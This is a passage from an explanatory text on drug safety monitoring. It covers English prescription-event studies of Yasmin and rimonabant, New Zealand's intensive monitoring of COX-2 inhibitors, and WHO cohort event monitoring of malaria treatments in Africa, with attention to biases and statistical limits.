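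Pearce, Layton and colleagues (2005), in *Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism reported in the Prescription Event Monitoring*, followed 15,645 women whose GPs had prescribed Yasmin between May and December 2002. The unit sent green forms six to twelve months after the first prescription. The researchers followed up 16 possible cases with a questionnaire and counted 13 cases. Five were deep vein thromboses, which are clots that usually form in the leg, and eight were pulmonary embolisms, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lungs. All 13 women had at least one other possible risk factor.

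The researchers calculated a rate from the 12,595 women for whom they knew how long each had taken the pill, a total of 9,482 woman-years. Thirteen cases in that time is a rate of 13.7 per 10,000 woman-years, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 23.4. Pearce and colleagues concluded that Yasmin was associated with clots, but warned that their rate might be biased and should be interpreted with caution.

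The 3,050 women missing from the denominator may bias the rate. Investigators ask more questions about a woman who has had a clot, so they are more likely to find out how long she took the pill. If the missing women took it for as long as the others on average, and none of them had an uncounted clot, the rate falls to about 11 per 10,000.

Missing forms are a larger problem. If only half of the forms came back, as is typical of PEM, the study has no data on half of the women. If none of those women had a clot, the true rate would be about 7 per 10,000. If GPs were less likely to return a form after a serious event, the true rate would be higher than 13.7.

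The comparison with women who take no pill still holds despite all this. The British medicines regulator, in its safety notice *Yasmin* (2011), estimated that about 1 in 10,000 of these women has a clot each year, so 9,482 woman-years should produce about one case. Even a rate of 7 per 10,000 is well above that. But the study could not compare Yasmin with the other pills a woman might take instead.

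#### Later studies with a comparison group

Later researchers did compare Yasmin with pills containing levonorgestrel, an older hormone, but they reached different conclusions, although many of their studies were much larger. The German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm describes a European study of 58,674 women who were starting or switching pills. Investigators sent them questionnaires every six months for an average of 2.4 years and checked serious events with their doctors. The rate of clots was 9.1 per 10,000 woman-years with drospirenone and 8.0 with levonorgestrel, and the investigators concluded that they had ruled out a doubling of the risk.

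In 2009, however, a Danish cohort study and a Dutch case-control study both found a higher risk with drospirenone. Two studies of medical databases, one American and one British, then supported this finding. The British researchers compared 61 women who had had clots with 215 similar women who had not. After adjusting for body weight, they found that the odds of a clot were 3.3 times as high with drospirenone as with levonorgestrel (95% interval 1.4 to 7.6).

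| Source | Clots counted | Drospirenone pills, per 10,000 woman-years | Levonorgestrel pills, per 10,000 woman-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Deep vein clots and pulmonary embolisms | 13.7 | no comparison |
| European cohort, in arznei-telegramm | Venous clots | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| British records, in RRM Academy | Non-fatal clots with no other identified cause | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Regulator's estimate, in *Yasmin* | Venous clots in otherwise healthy women | 3 to 4 | no figure |

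The drospirenone rates differ sixfold, largely because the studies counted different things. The British database study excluded women whose clots had another identifiable cause. Every woman with a clot in the PEM study had a possible risk factor, so many might not have qualified for the database study. Comparing the PEM rate for Yasmin with the database rate for levonorgestrel would make Yasmin appear 15 times as dangerous, a conclusion neither study supports.

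In June 2011 the regulator decided that the evidence as a whole clearly showed a higher risk of clots with Yasmin than with levonorgestrel pills. It advised that levonorgestrel pills were the safest for women starting or changing contraception, but stressed that clots were rare with either and that women did not need to stop taking Yasmin. But a later study, which followed 85,109 women for two to six years and lost track of only 3.3% of them, again found similar rates of clots with drospirenone and levonorgestrel.

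A comparison group of the same size as the PEM cohort would not have settled the question either. If the levonorgestrel rate is 8 per 10,000 woman-years and drospirenone doubles it, investigators with 9,482 woman-years in each group would expect about 8 clots in the levonorgestrel group and 15 in the drospirenone group. They would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would need about 29,000 woman-years in each group for an 80% chance.

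### Missing forms, and doctors who are paid to reply

Non-response affects every PEM study. It does little harm if the missing patients resemble the others, but it distorts the results if a doctor's decision to reply depends on what happened to the patient.

Suppose the unit sends out 20,000 forms and 1% of the patients, 200 people, have had a particular reaction. GPs return half of the forms for everyone else. If they return 70% of the forms for patients who had the reaction, because there is something to report, the measured rate is 1.4%. If they return only 30%, perhaps because those patients soon stopped the drug and the doctor has little to report, the measured rate is 0.6%. The overall response rate is about 50% in both cases, so the unit cannot use it to tell which error has occurred or how large it is.

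The comparison between the first month and the next five is less vulnerable to missing cases. If doctors leave out the same proportion of cases from both periods, both rates fall by that proportion and their ratio stays the same. But the ratio changes if doctors are more willing to reply about patients who reacted badly immediately.

The unit introduced modified PEM to try to address both non-response and the lack of a comparator. It still finds patients from prescriptions, and GPs still report all events, but the form is longer and tailored to particular questions, and GPs receive a modest payment for the extra time. The median response rate in these studies was 64% by 2011, compared with about 50% in standard PEM.

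The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In some modified studies, the unit first sends GPs a short form to check whether the patient is eligible, then calculates the response rate only from the longer form that follows. If GPs returned 70% of the short forms and 64% of the long forms that followed, the unit would have full information on only 45% of the patients it had asked about.

A higher response rate also does not guarantee less bias. If payment raised the return rate from 50% to 64% for unaffected patients and from 70% to 90% for those with a reaction, the measured rate in the example would still be about 1.4%. Payment reduces bias only if it persuades doctors to return the forms they would otherwise have been most likely to withhold.

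The longer form allows better comparisons because GPs also report the other illnesses, treatments and risk factors a patient had before starting the drug. Investigators can adjust for these when they compare groups within the cohort, for example to see whether patients who switched from another drug fared worse than those who had taken nothing before. They cannot detect a risk shared by all users of the drug this way.

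The form can also cover the months before treatment, so that each patient serves as their own comparison. This works especially well when a company changes the formulation of an existing medicine. The unit used modified PEM when new versions of two asthma inhalers, Flixotide and Seretide, came into use in England. The patients had the same illness before and after the change, which avoided much of the difficulty that arose with hay fever.

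#### Depression and rimonabant

The same design is harder to interpret for a new drug. In a modified study published in 2011, the unit looked at whether the weight-loss drug rimonabant caused depression. Depression is common enough among obese people that the researchers would have learned little from a simple count of cases, so they compared depressive episodes before and after patients started the drug.

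This kind of comparison depends on the patients whose condition changed. In an invented cohort of 10,000 patients, 120 were depressed only in the six months before treatment, 180 only in the six months after, and 15 in both. The comparison leaves out those 15 and the 9,685 who were depressed in neither period. The ratio of the other two groups is 180 to 120, or 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.9.

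The increase could reflect how doctors chose patients, even though it looks like good evidence of harm. The design removes differences between people that do not change over the year, such as sex or a family history of depression. But trials had linked rimonabant to depression, so doctors had reason to avoid prescribing it to patients who were already depressed. If 60 patients were not prescribed the drug for that reason, they would be missing from the "before" count. Including them would raise that count to 180, the same as after treatment, and there would be no sign of harm.

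Investigators can reduce this problem by looking separately at people with and without a history of depression, which the longer form allows. They can also use the self-controlled case series, which needs detailed information only from people who had the event. It compares how often the event occurred while they were taking the drug with how often it occurred at other times. The standard form of the method assumes that the event does not affect whether someone later takes the drug, so the same difficulty would arise with rimonabant.

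The study also came too late to influence decisions about rimonabant. European regulators had suspended sales of the drug in October 2008 because of its psychiatric effects, more than two years before the study appeared.

In modified PEM, the unit sets the size of each cohort according to the question, which saves money and makes it possible to study drugs that few people take. But if a question about depression needs only 3,000 patients, the study is more likely than a larger one to miss a rare reaction that nobody expected.

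### Japan's version

Japan's version of PEM, which had a concurrent control group, has been suspended since 2004, though pharmacists had by then begun their own form of event monitoring (Takahashi, Ooba and colleagues, 2022, *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*). The English unit had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because a single office already received GPs' prescriptions from the whole country.

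### The unit in 2025 and 2026

*Director of the Drug Safety Research Unit to step down next year* (2024), which announced Saad Shakir's retirement, says that modified PEM has superseded the simple PEM studies the Southampton unit ran 25 years earlier. While Shakir was director, the unit also began to study drugs given in hospital, which the prescription records did not cover.

In a leaflet, the Drug Safety Research Unit (2023) claimed to have completed more than 120 drug safety studies in general practice and hospitals. It had completed 109 standard PEM studies alone by 2011, so it probably finished far fewer studies in the next twelve years than in the previous twelve.

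The Drug Safety Research Unit has replaced simple PEM with patient registries, studies of how doctors use drugs, and checks on whether safety measures work, according to its entry in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue of research centres (EMA, *Drug Safety Research Unit (DSRU)*, 2021, updated January 2026). It also analyses the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large database of anonymised GP records. Researchers using such a database do not need to post forms and can choose a comparison group from the same records, but they depend on what doctors happened to record and cannot add their own questions.

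The unit remains not-for-profit, and the catalogue entry says it is interested in research funded by drug companies. Its 2023 leaflet invites companies to hire it for their next safety study. In the years after the first pilot studies, the unit tried to follow most new drugs that enough GPs were likely to prescribe. If companies now choose which drugs it studies, it is less likely to find a harm that neither the company nor the regulator has thought to ask about.

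In March 2025 the unit appointed Linda Härmark as its director (PharmaTimes, *Linda Härmark*, 2025). She came from Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, whose monitoring programme collects reports from patients instead of doctors.

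## New Zealand's Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme

New Zealand began following the users of selected new medicines in 1977, while Dollery and Inman were still debating how Britain might do it. The Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme (IMMP), based at the University of Otago in Dunedin, ran until 2013. Like the Southampton unit, it found patients through their prescriptions and sent questionnaires to their doctors. But New Zealand had only about four million people, so the programme needed several years to build a large cohort. It made up for this partly by collecting information from more sources and by having a doctor review individual reports. WHO later adapted the approach for malaria medicines.

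### Choosing medicines and finding their users

The programme could follow only a few medicines at a time, and its advisory panel reviewed the list of monitored medicines with Medsafe, the national regulator. One reason for choosing a medicine was that it worked in a new way. According to Medsafe (2004), the arthritis drugs rofecoxib (Vioxx) and celecoxib (Celebrex) joined the list in December 2000 because they were the first of a new class, the COX-2 inhibitors. These drugs relieve pain and inflammation with less damage to the stomach than older anti-inflammatories.

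Pharmacists throughout the country told the programme who had received a monitored medicine. They filled in forms by hand and returned them in prepaid envelopes, according to *An overview of pharmacoepidemiology in New Zealand* (Nishtala, Ndukwe and colleagues, 2017). They recorded some prescriptions only afterwards, which made the records less reliable.

This laborious system usefully included medicines that the government did not subsidise. The government paid nothing towards COX-2 inhibitors, so it had no accurate figures on their use. When officials reviewed the drugs in 2005, they used the programme's records from four years earlier. According to Medsafe's *Minutes of a Meeting between the Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee* (2005), these showed that most patients took the drugs for acute pain or osteoarthritis and relatively few for inflammatory arthritis.

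The programme learned about events in three main ways:

- It sent questionnaires to the prescribing doctors, asking about all adverse events since the patient started the medicine.
- It added reports from the national spontaneous reporting scheme. Medsafe's bulletin for doctors asked them to report suspected reactions to any new medicine, but all events for medicines on the programme.
- It matched patients against other databases, including records of deaths and hospital admissions.

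The third source could reveal events that the prescriber never heard about. If a patient moved to another city and died there of a heart attack, the original doctor might return a blank form or none at all, but the national records would still include the death.

Adding spontaneous reports also meant that publicity could raise the measured rate of an event even if harm had not increased. To check for this, the programme used "incidents", events that its assessors thought the drug was unlikely to have caused. If doctors reported twice as much dizziness for one drug as for another, but also twice as many incidents such as insect bites and sports injuries, more thorough reporting could explain the whole difference. This check works less well if publicity affects only one kind of event, or if one drug's users are frailer and have more health problems of every kind.

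### What repeat prescriptions reveal

A single prescription shows that someone probably started a medicine, and a series of them gives an idea of how long the person took it. If a woman collects a 30-day supply of tablets on 1 March, 31 March and 30 April and never returns, she probably stopped by the end of May. If her doctor reports a rash on 10 May, she was probably still taking the tablets when it appeared, and the rash may be why she stopped.

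Investigators can use these dates to estimate each patient's time at risk. In England, Kubota's denominator for the hay fever tablet cetirizine evidently included many months after people had stopped taking it. Records of repeat prescriptions would have shown much of this time off the drug. Investigators in the New Zealand programme could also study why patients stopped and how doctors' prescribing changed over several years.

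The records are less informative about medicines that people take only when they need them. Thirty tablets for joint pain might last a month or half a year, and some patients never finish the packet. Gaps between prescriptions can still help show whether a drug is causing a symptom. If a patient's headaches stop during a two-month gap and return with the next packet, the drug is more likely to be the cause than if the headaches continue throughout.

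### How a doctor judged each event

Finney wanted doctors to report events without judging their cause. The New Zealand programme followed this approach, but a doctor who could see the reports from the whole cohort judged the cause later. David Coulter, the programme's director for many years, did all the initial clinical coding of events for the two COX-2 inhibitors.

An assessor has four main things to consider, and each can mislead.

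| Consideration | Evidence that points to the drug | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The event began after the first dose and within a plausible period | Early symptoms of the illness may have led to the prescription |
| Effect of stopping | The patient recovered after stopping the drug | Many complaints go away without any change in treatment |
| Effect of restarting | The problem came back with the drug | An illness that comes and goes can return by coincidence |
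| Other explanations | No other illness or medicine accounts for the event | The real cause may be undiagnosed or missing from the notes |

Under WHO's grading system, the link between a drug and an event is "possible" if the timing fits but another illness could explain the event. It is "probable" if the patient also recovers after stopping the drug and no other explanation is likely. A "certain" grade normally requires more, such as the problem returning when the patient restarts the drug. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose after a serious reaction, so most of this evidence comes from patients who restart it for their own reasons.

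A few good cases can amount to a signal even if nobody knows the background rate. Suppose five patients on a new drug lose their memory, and all five recover within a week of stopping it. If a fifth of such episodes would clear up within a week anyway, the chance of all five doing so is about 1 in 3,000. But the calculation is misleading if doctors report only the patients who recover. Asking about every patient in the cohort reduces this bias.

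This kind of assessment is much less useful for heart attacks. Stopping the drug does not reverse a heart attack, nobody would restart the drug as a test, and an older patient nearly always has other risk factors. The assessor can confirm that the event was a heart attack and that the patient was taking the drug at the time, but only a comparison of rates can show whether the drug increases the risk.

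### The record of signals

In *The New Zealand Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme in pro-active safety surveillance*, a ten-year assessment, Coulter (2000) counted 153 signals from 11 drugs, or about 14 per drug. The programme had told the regulator about 132 of them (86%) before they appeared in the medical literature. The average cohort had 10,964 patients, about the same size as in England. That was about 1 in 365 New Zealanders, which helps explain why the average study took 58 months.

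Although these studies were long, the programme's staff could warn the regulator as soon as a few convincing cases arrived, without waiting for a complete cohort. The English unit, by contrast, waited months before sending out each form.

The 86% figure measures how quickly the programme reported signals, not how often they were right. A false alarm that nobody ever published anything about would still count as notified before publication. The comparison is also quite lenient, because journals take months to publish a report and a drug company may know about a reaction long before then. Coulter concluded that the method was effective and cost-efficient even with limited resources. The count supports the claim that the programme was quick, but establishing its accuracy would require a separate check of all 153 signals.

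In 2006 the programme's researchers reviewed the reactions it had found that doctors had not previously recognised. Their recent examples covered five drugs:

- **Sibutramine**, for weight loss: memory loss, and a delay in the heart's electrical recovery between beats (QT prolongation).
- **Sumatriptan**, for migraine: activation of pain.
- **Risperidone**, for psychosis: nosebleeds.
- **Celecoxib and rofecoxib**: psychiatric and visual disturbances with both, and psoriasis with rofecoxib.

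The researchers tested a signal by looking for similar cases in other countries' records and in the international database that WHO's collaborating centre keeps in Uppsala, Sweden. More cases make a coincidence less likely, but these reports did not include the number of people who had used the medicine.

Some of these signals have since gained support. Official product information lists nosebleeds for risperidone and blurred vision for celecoxib. Such a listing is weaker evidence than confirmation in a controlled study, because companies and regulators also list reactions they consider only reasonably possible. Other signals remained unresolved. European regulators suspended sibutramine in 2010 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among high-risk patients who took it, but this does not confirm the New Zealand signal, which was for QT prolongation. Rofecoxib was withdrawn in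 2004, which left little opportunity to find out whether it caused psoriasis.

### Comparing celecoxib with rofecoxib

The best-documented case of a first warning leading to official advice is that of heart attacks and strokes in people taking COX-2 inhibitors. The first warning came from VIGOR, a trial published in 2000, rather than from the programme. Patients taking rofecoxib in that trial had more cardiovascular events than those taking naproxen, an older anti-inflammatory. A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo and found a difference after 18 months. The manufacturer withdrew the drug worldwide at the start of October 2004.

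Doctors then needed to know whether celecoxib, the most popular alternative, had the same risk. The programme was well placed to investigate because it had listed users of both drugs from December 2000 to November 2001. But by the time of the withdrawal it had completed follow-up for only about 11,000 of nearly 59,000 patients. Its staff decided to analyse those results immediately. According to the university's press release on Scoop, *Celebrex risks cardiovascular problems*, this was the first study to compare the two drugs' cardiovascular risks directly in ordinary use.

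The programme published the size of the cohorts, and the NZ Herald reported the number of events:

| | Rofecoxib | Celecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the full cohort | 26,403 | 32,446 |
| Patients with complete follow-up | 4,882 (18%) | 6,267 (19%) |
| Heart attacks and strokes among them | 16 | 37 |
| Events per 1,000 patients | 3.3 | 5.9 |

The risk per patient was 1.8 times as high with celecoxib as with rofecoxib, but patients had taken celecoxib for longer, which gave them more time to have a heart attack. The researchers therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares each patient who has an event with everyone still under observation at the same point in follow-up. The model produces a hazard ratio, the risk with one drug divided by the risk with the other at any given time. Allowing for time in this way removed almost all of the apparent excess, giving a hazard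 ratio for celecoxib compared with rofecoxib of 1.07 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.93) before any other adjustment.

The celecoxib patients were also older. After the researchers adjusted for age, the ratio fell to 0.94 (95% interval 0.51 to 1.70). They then adjusted for sex, the reason for treatment, existing heart disease, use of other anti-inflammatories and whether patients took the drug only as needed. None of these adjustments changed the result much.

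#### How much the interval allows

Mira Harrison-Woolrych, who led the study and the programme, told the NZ Herald that the result added to evidence of a "class effect", meaning a risk shared by all COX-2 inhibitors. She warned that 11,000 patients might be too few to detect small differences.

The study could also have missed fairly large differences. The interval runs from about half of rofecoxib's risk to 70% above it. With 53 events, the researchers had an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference only if one drug carried about 2.3 times the risk of the other.

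The study also could not show by itself that either drug was harmful, because it had no comparison group taking neither drug. Combining it with trials of rofecoxib gives a rough estimate of celecoxib's risk. *Going against the flow* (2005) cites an analysis of 18 trials in which rofecoxib multiplied the risk of a heart attack by 2.24 (95% interval 1.24 to 4.02). Multiplying this by the New Zealand ratio of 0.94 suggests that celecoxib roughly doubles the risk. But the combined uncertainty in the two figures gives an interval of about 0.9 to 4.9, which includes the possibility of no added risk. The calculation also assumes that results for heart attacks in trials apply to heart attacks and strokes in ordinary patients.

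At the same event rates, following up the remaining patients would have brought the total to about 280 events. If the ratio had stayed at 0.94, its interval would have narrowed to about 0.73 to 1.21. The interval for celecoxib's own risk would have narrowed to about 1.1 to 4.0, which would have been modest evidence that celecoxib was harmful. The result for the first 19% of patients is also a reliable guide to the rest only if the order of follow-up was unrelated to their risk.

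Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, called the study incorrect, misleading and "extremely irresponsible". A company spokesman told the NZ Herald that the study did not take individual cardiovascular risk into account, and pointed to an American study of 1.3 million people that had found no increased risk with celecoxib. The first criticism was only partly fair, because the researchers had adjusted for age and existing heart disease, though the adjustments they listed did not include smoking or high blood pressure. The American study was a stronger objection, since a study of that size can detect much smaller differences.

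The New Zealand data did have the advantage that the programme had followed up these patients by the time rofecoxib was withdrawn, so publicity about the withdrawal could not have influenced what their doctors reported.

#### From the comparison to advice for doctors

Officials used the programme's results before publication. On 11 February 2005 they met the chair of the Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee, which advises the government on drug safety. The minutes cite preliminary IMMP data, in which 5% of events with celecoxib occurred in the first week, as evidence of a risk from short-term use. If these were the same 37 events, 5% is two people. That is very weak evidence, because even if celecoxib had no effect and every patient was followed for a year, about 0.7 of the 37 events would be expected in the first week by chance, and more if follow-up was shorter.

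On 22 February, Medsafe advised doctors to stop COX-2 inhibitors immediately in anyone who had had a heart attack or stroke or was at high risk of one. Other patients were to discuss alternatives at their next appointment.

The full committee met on 15 March with the New Zealand comparison among its papers, but Medsafe's *Minutes of the 121st Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee Meeting* (2005) show that its discussion of celecoxib's risk relied on trials and overseas database studies. The most persuasive was a trial in which patients taking 200 mg of celecoxib twice a day had 2.5 times the risk of those taking a placebo (95% interval 1.0 to 6.3), and patients taking double that dose had 3.4 times the risk (1.4 to 8.3). The committee reasoned that if two drugs in a class reliably increase a risk, probably by the same mechanism, regulators should assume that the others do too until the companies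 show otherwise. It recommended that nobody who had had a heart attack or stroke should take celecoxib, and that other patients should use it mainly for short periods after trying alternatives.

The programme contributed to a decision that rested mostly on other evidence. It had monitored rofecoxib for nearly four years but was not the first to find the drug's most serious harm. If rofecoxib multiplied the risk by 2.24, it caused about nine of the 16 events in its users, but a doctor reading the 16 reports could not have told those nine from the other seven. The same difficulty arose with anxiety after varenicline.

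### Funding and closure

The Ministry of Health paid for most of the programme. Some drug companies also gave money, but they attached no conditions and had no say in the analysis or publications. The programme was therefore more independent than a unit that companies hire to study their own drugs, but it depended on one main funder.

On 4 March 2004 the university received notice that its funding would end on 30 June. Medsafe's May bulletin for doctors omitted the usual page on the programme and the request to report all events for monitored medicines. Medsafe explained that it was uncertain which medicines would stay on the programme. According to Medsafe's *Minutes of the 118th Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee Meeting* (2004), committee members thought Medsafe had acted prematurely and asked it to publish an updated list in the next issue.

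The pharmacologist Andrew Herxheimer took the dispute to the *British Medical Journal* in an open letter to the health minister. Matheson (2004), in *Open letter to Annette King, Minister of Health, New Zealand*, replied that Herxheimer was misleading readers by claiming that Medsafe intended to stop the funding. He pointed out that the ministry had given the national pharmacovigilance centre extra money to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine by a different method, and he criticised the programme for relying on many sources and working largely on paper. A reply in the journal cited the March notice as proof of Medsafe's intention and argued that the programme had no working alternative to paper.

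The programme survived but remained short of money. In March 2005 Harrison-Woolrych told the committee that all the programme's resources were committed to other medicines, so further work on the COX-2 inhibitors would depend on new funding. Members agreed that the programme could continue with the patients it had already listed if the drug companies paid. Follow-up of the other 48,000 patients therefore depended partly on funding from companies whose products might be harmed by the findings.

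The programme still had a page in Medsafe's *Prescriber Update* (2009). Nishtala and colleagues give 2013 as its final year but do not explain why it closed, and the reason appears to be undocumented. The earlier funding dispute and the reliance on handwritten forms are plausible causes, but neither establishes why the programme closed nine years after the dispute.

No single scheme took over its work. The national centre continued to collect spontaneous reports. According to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, the centre's database holds 110,000 reports, and New Zealand has had the world's highest reporting rate per person for two decades. A separate programme for intensive monitoring of vaccines was still running in 2017.

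Medsafe also runs a scheme called M², in which it names a medicine and a suspected reaction and asks for further reports. Medsafe's past examples include hallucinations with melatonin. In January 2026 Medsafe issued a notice about lasting loss of vision in people taking semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Unlike the IMMP, M² starts from a suspected reaction and does not count a medicine's users.

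Researchers can now count users through the government's database of subsidised prescriptions and link them to hospital and death records. One team used four years of linked data to show that proton pump inhibitors, a common treatment for stomach acid, were associated with a higher risk of a type of kidney inflammation. But such studies miss complaints that don't lead to a hospital admission, such as mild memory loss or nosebleeds. They also cannot count users of unsubsidised medicines, so the database would not have included rofecoxib or celecoxib.

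## Cohort event monitoring of malaria medicines in Africa

David Coulter of the New Zealand programme also drafted WHO's handbook on monitoring malaria medicines, after two training courses in Zambia and Ghana in 2007. The New Zealand method relied on pharmacists' records of who had received each medicine. Countries such as Ghana had no such records, so the handbook based monitoring in clinics instead.

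### Why WHO adapted the method

By the early 2000s, malaria parasites in much of Africa had become resistant to chloroquine, the usual treatment since the 1940s. Governments replaced it with artemisinin-based combinations, which pair a fast-acting artemisinin drug with a partner that stays in the body longer. Nigeria and Ghana switched in 2005 and Tanzania in 2006. The two most common choices were artesunate-amodiaquine and artemether-lumefantrine.

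Public health programmes worldwide bought 181 million courses of these combinations in 2010, according to *Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring in a rural district* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012). At that scale, a reaction affecting 1 patient in 20,000 would harm about 9,000 people a year.

Most of the early safety data came from trials in Southeast Asia, as Bassi, Osakwe and colleagues (2013) point out in *Safety of Artemisinin-Based Combination Therapies in Nigeria*. African trials had concentrated on young children, who are at the highest risk of dying from malaria, so doctors knew less about reactions in older children and adults. Many patients in ordinary clinics also had HIV or tuberculosis, or were taking other medicines.

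Spontaneous reporting did little to fill the gap. Between September 2009 and June 2012, national officials in Tanzania received only 89 reports about the lumefantrine combination from 21 regions, although the country was using about 20 million doses a year. The English method was not an option either. In Ghana, patients kept their own paper notes and moved between hospitals, private clinics and drug shops (Dodoo, Fogg and colleagues, 2014, *A cohort-event monitoring study to describe the profile of adverse events*), so no single doctor could report what had happened to them.

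Talisuna, Staedke and D'Alessandro (2006), in *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa*, thought that following a cohort was the best method in principle but the least practical, because it was expensive and laborious. They expected the hardest part to be finding people who had taken the medicine, and suggested working in districts where researchers already kept a register of every household. WHO's procedure avoids this search by enrolling patients at the clinic, but it leaves out people who buy their tablets from a shop.

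### From the clinic to the national centre

The Tanzanian programme followed WHO's procedure closely. When a woman arrives with a fever and the clinician prescribes a malaria medicine, staff ask whether she is willing to take part. They then take these steps:

1. **Before treatment**, they record her contact details, test results, existing illnesses and every medicine she has taken in the past seven days. They also ask about any health problem that began in those seven days.
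2. **A week later**, she returns to the clinic and staff ask about any new or worse symptoms. If she does not come back, they try to reach her by mobile phone.
3. **At the national centre**, staff enter both forms into a database and code each event with a dictionary based on New Zealand's.
4. **Specialists** then use WHO's grades to judge how likely it is that the medicine caused each event.

The patient is the main source of reports in the African studies, whereas in England doctors reported events from their notes. Investigators can therefore learn about symptoms that a patient would never have mentioned to a doctor, such as a bout of dizziness. But they depend on the patient's memory, or on a parent's account if the patient is a small child. Staff also know about the study when they prescribe, whereas English GPs learned of it months afterwards.

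### Nigeria's pilot of 3,010 patients

Bassi and colleagues ran the Nigerian pilot in six hospitals and clinics, one in each of the country's geopolitical zones, between January and April 2009. They enrolled 3,010 patients whose fever a doctor had diagnosed as malaria, and did not require a laboratory test. Doctors examined the patients on days 3 and 7.

Staff saw 2,963 patients at least once and lost only 24 to follow-up. They paid towards patients' transport, gave them mosquito nets at the second visit, and visited or telephoned those who stayed away. Some of the absent patients said they had stayed away because of unpleasant symptoms, so a study that relied on voluntary visits would have missed events.

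The staff recorded 176 events among 1,061 patients on the lumefantrine combination (about 17 per 100 patients) and 1,306 among 1,902 on the amodiaquine combination (about 69 per 100). However, the published summary gives each symptom as a percentage of all events recorded for that medicine, which can mislead in the same way as the English comparisons of unrelated drugs.

| Event | Lumefantrine: share of events | Amodiaquine: share of events | Lumefantrine: per 100 patients | Amodiaquine: per 100 patients |
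|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weakness | 25.0% | 36.6% | 4.1 | 25.1 |
| Dizziness | 11.9% | 17.2% | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Vomiting | 8.0% | 10.2% | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Abdominal pain | 8.5% | 7.1% | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Loss of appetite | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Loss of appetite made up a larger share of events with lumefantrine than with amodiaquine, but it was more than twice as common among patients who took amodiaquine.

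Most events began within three days, lasted about three days and had cleared or eased by day 7. Three children on amodiaquine had life-threatening events. Two had twitching and foaming at the mouth, and the third had severe anaemia and needed a blood transfusion. Severe malaria can cause convulsions and anaemia too, and nobody formally assessed causality.

#### Was the difference due to the medicine?

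Bassi and colleagues argue that if malaria had caused most of the events, both groups should have had similar numbers of them. This is a good argument if the groups were alike in other ways. Staff were supposed to alternate the two medicines, which should have produced groups of almost equal size. But 1,919 patients received amodiaquine and 1,068 received lumefantrine, so something else must have influenced the choice. Bassi and colleagues attribute the difference in group size to local clinical practice.

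Age is unlikely to explain the fourfold difference. The lumefantrine group was younger, and toddlers cannot report dizziness, but in Tanzania, where everyone took lumefantrine, the oldest patients reported only 2.6 times as many events as the youngest. A greater concern is that some clinics might have used more amodiaquine and also asked about symptoms more thoroughly.

The larger programme that followed had more balanced groups. *Cohort event monitoring of patients treated for uncomplicated malaria with artemisinin-based combination therapies* (2016) covers 10,259 patients in hospitals and community pharmacies, with 4,896 on amodiaquine and 5,363 on lumefantrine. Bassi and colleagues had recommended a single visit on day 7, but the programme kept both visits. The summary gives the number of patients monitored but not the number lost to follow-up.

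The investigators recorded 6,102 events, at rates of 86 per 100 patients on amodiaquine and 35 per 100 on lumefantrine. Weakness was again the most common event, with an incidence of 30.8% on amodiaquine and 7.5% on lumefantrine. According to the summary, 4,233 amodiaquine patients (86.5%) had at least one event, but 4,233 must be a count of events, because it and the lumefantrine figure of 1,869 add up to exactly 6,102. The proportion of amodiaquine patients with an event was therefore lower than 86.5%.

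Patients taking amodiaquine had about 4.1 times as many events as those taking lumefantrine in the pilot, and 2.5 times as many in the larger programme. The difference persisted, which is good evidence that amodiaquine is harder to tolerate. But the ratio changed so much that the medicine was probably not the only cause.

Both groups of investigators concluded that the combinations were well tolerated, which is fair if it means that few patients suffered serious harm. But Bassi and colleagues warned that unpleasant symptoms might lead patients to change or abandon their treatment, and patients who stop early may not be cured.

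### Telling the medicine from the malaria

Malaria causes headaches, vomiting, dizziness and weakness, and so do the medicines. If a patient has a headache two days after starting treatment, either could be the cause. Staff ask about the week before treatment so they can exclude symptoms the patient already had.

Brasseur and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Between 2001 and 2009, nurses at rural clinics in Senegal enrolled 3,708 patients with laboratory-confirmed malaria and gave them the amodiaquine combination. The nurses graded ten common symptoms from 0 (absent) to 4 (very severe) before treatment and at visits over the next 28 days.

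The investigators recorded 1,144 events after treatment, of which 688 were new or more severe than before. Patients already had the other 456 (40%) when they arrived at the clinic. Excluding these made little difference for diarrhoea, where 57 of 68 cases were new or worse, but removed about half of the vertigo cases. Without the first set of questions, the investigators would have attributed to the medicine hundreds of symptoms that began before patients took it.

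#### What the earlier symptoms cannot settle

A new symptom can still come from malaria. Someone who starts treatment on the first day of the illness may begin vomiting on the second because the medicine has not yet cleared the parasites. The correction can also exclude a real reaction. If a medicine prolongs a headache that would otherwise have ended, but does not make it more severe, investigators will attribute it to the malaria.

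They also cannot simply compare how often a symptom occurred before and after treatment. In Tanzania, 40.5% of patients had a headache in the week before treatment, and 2.3% reported a new or worse one in the week after. Patients came to the clinic because they were ill, and most then recovered. Even if the medicine had caused headaches in 1% of patients, the overall figure would have fallen steeply.

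Comparing the medicine with a second one is more useful. For example, 24 in 1,000 patients might develop a new or worse headache on one combination and 10 in 1,000 on another. If the patients are similar and both medicines clear malaria equally quickly, the first causes about 14 more headaches per 1,000 patients than the second. The comparison can't show how many of the other 10 are caused by malaria and how many by an effect that both medicines share.

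The method also depends on staff filling in the first form properly. In Senegal, staff recorded at least one symptom before treatment for under 2% of patients in 2003, but for over 90% in 2001 and from 2007 onwards. All of these patients had confirmed malaria, so their actual symptoms cannot have varied that much. Nurses recorded the fewest symptoms in the years when they enrolled the most patients. If a busy nurse leaves the first form blank, a headache that began before treatment will look new at the next visit.

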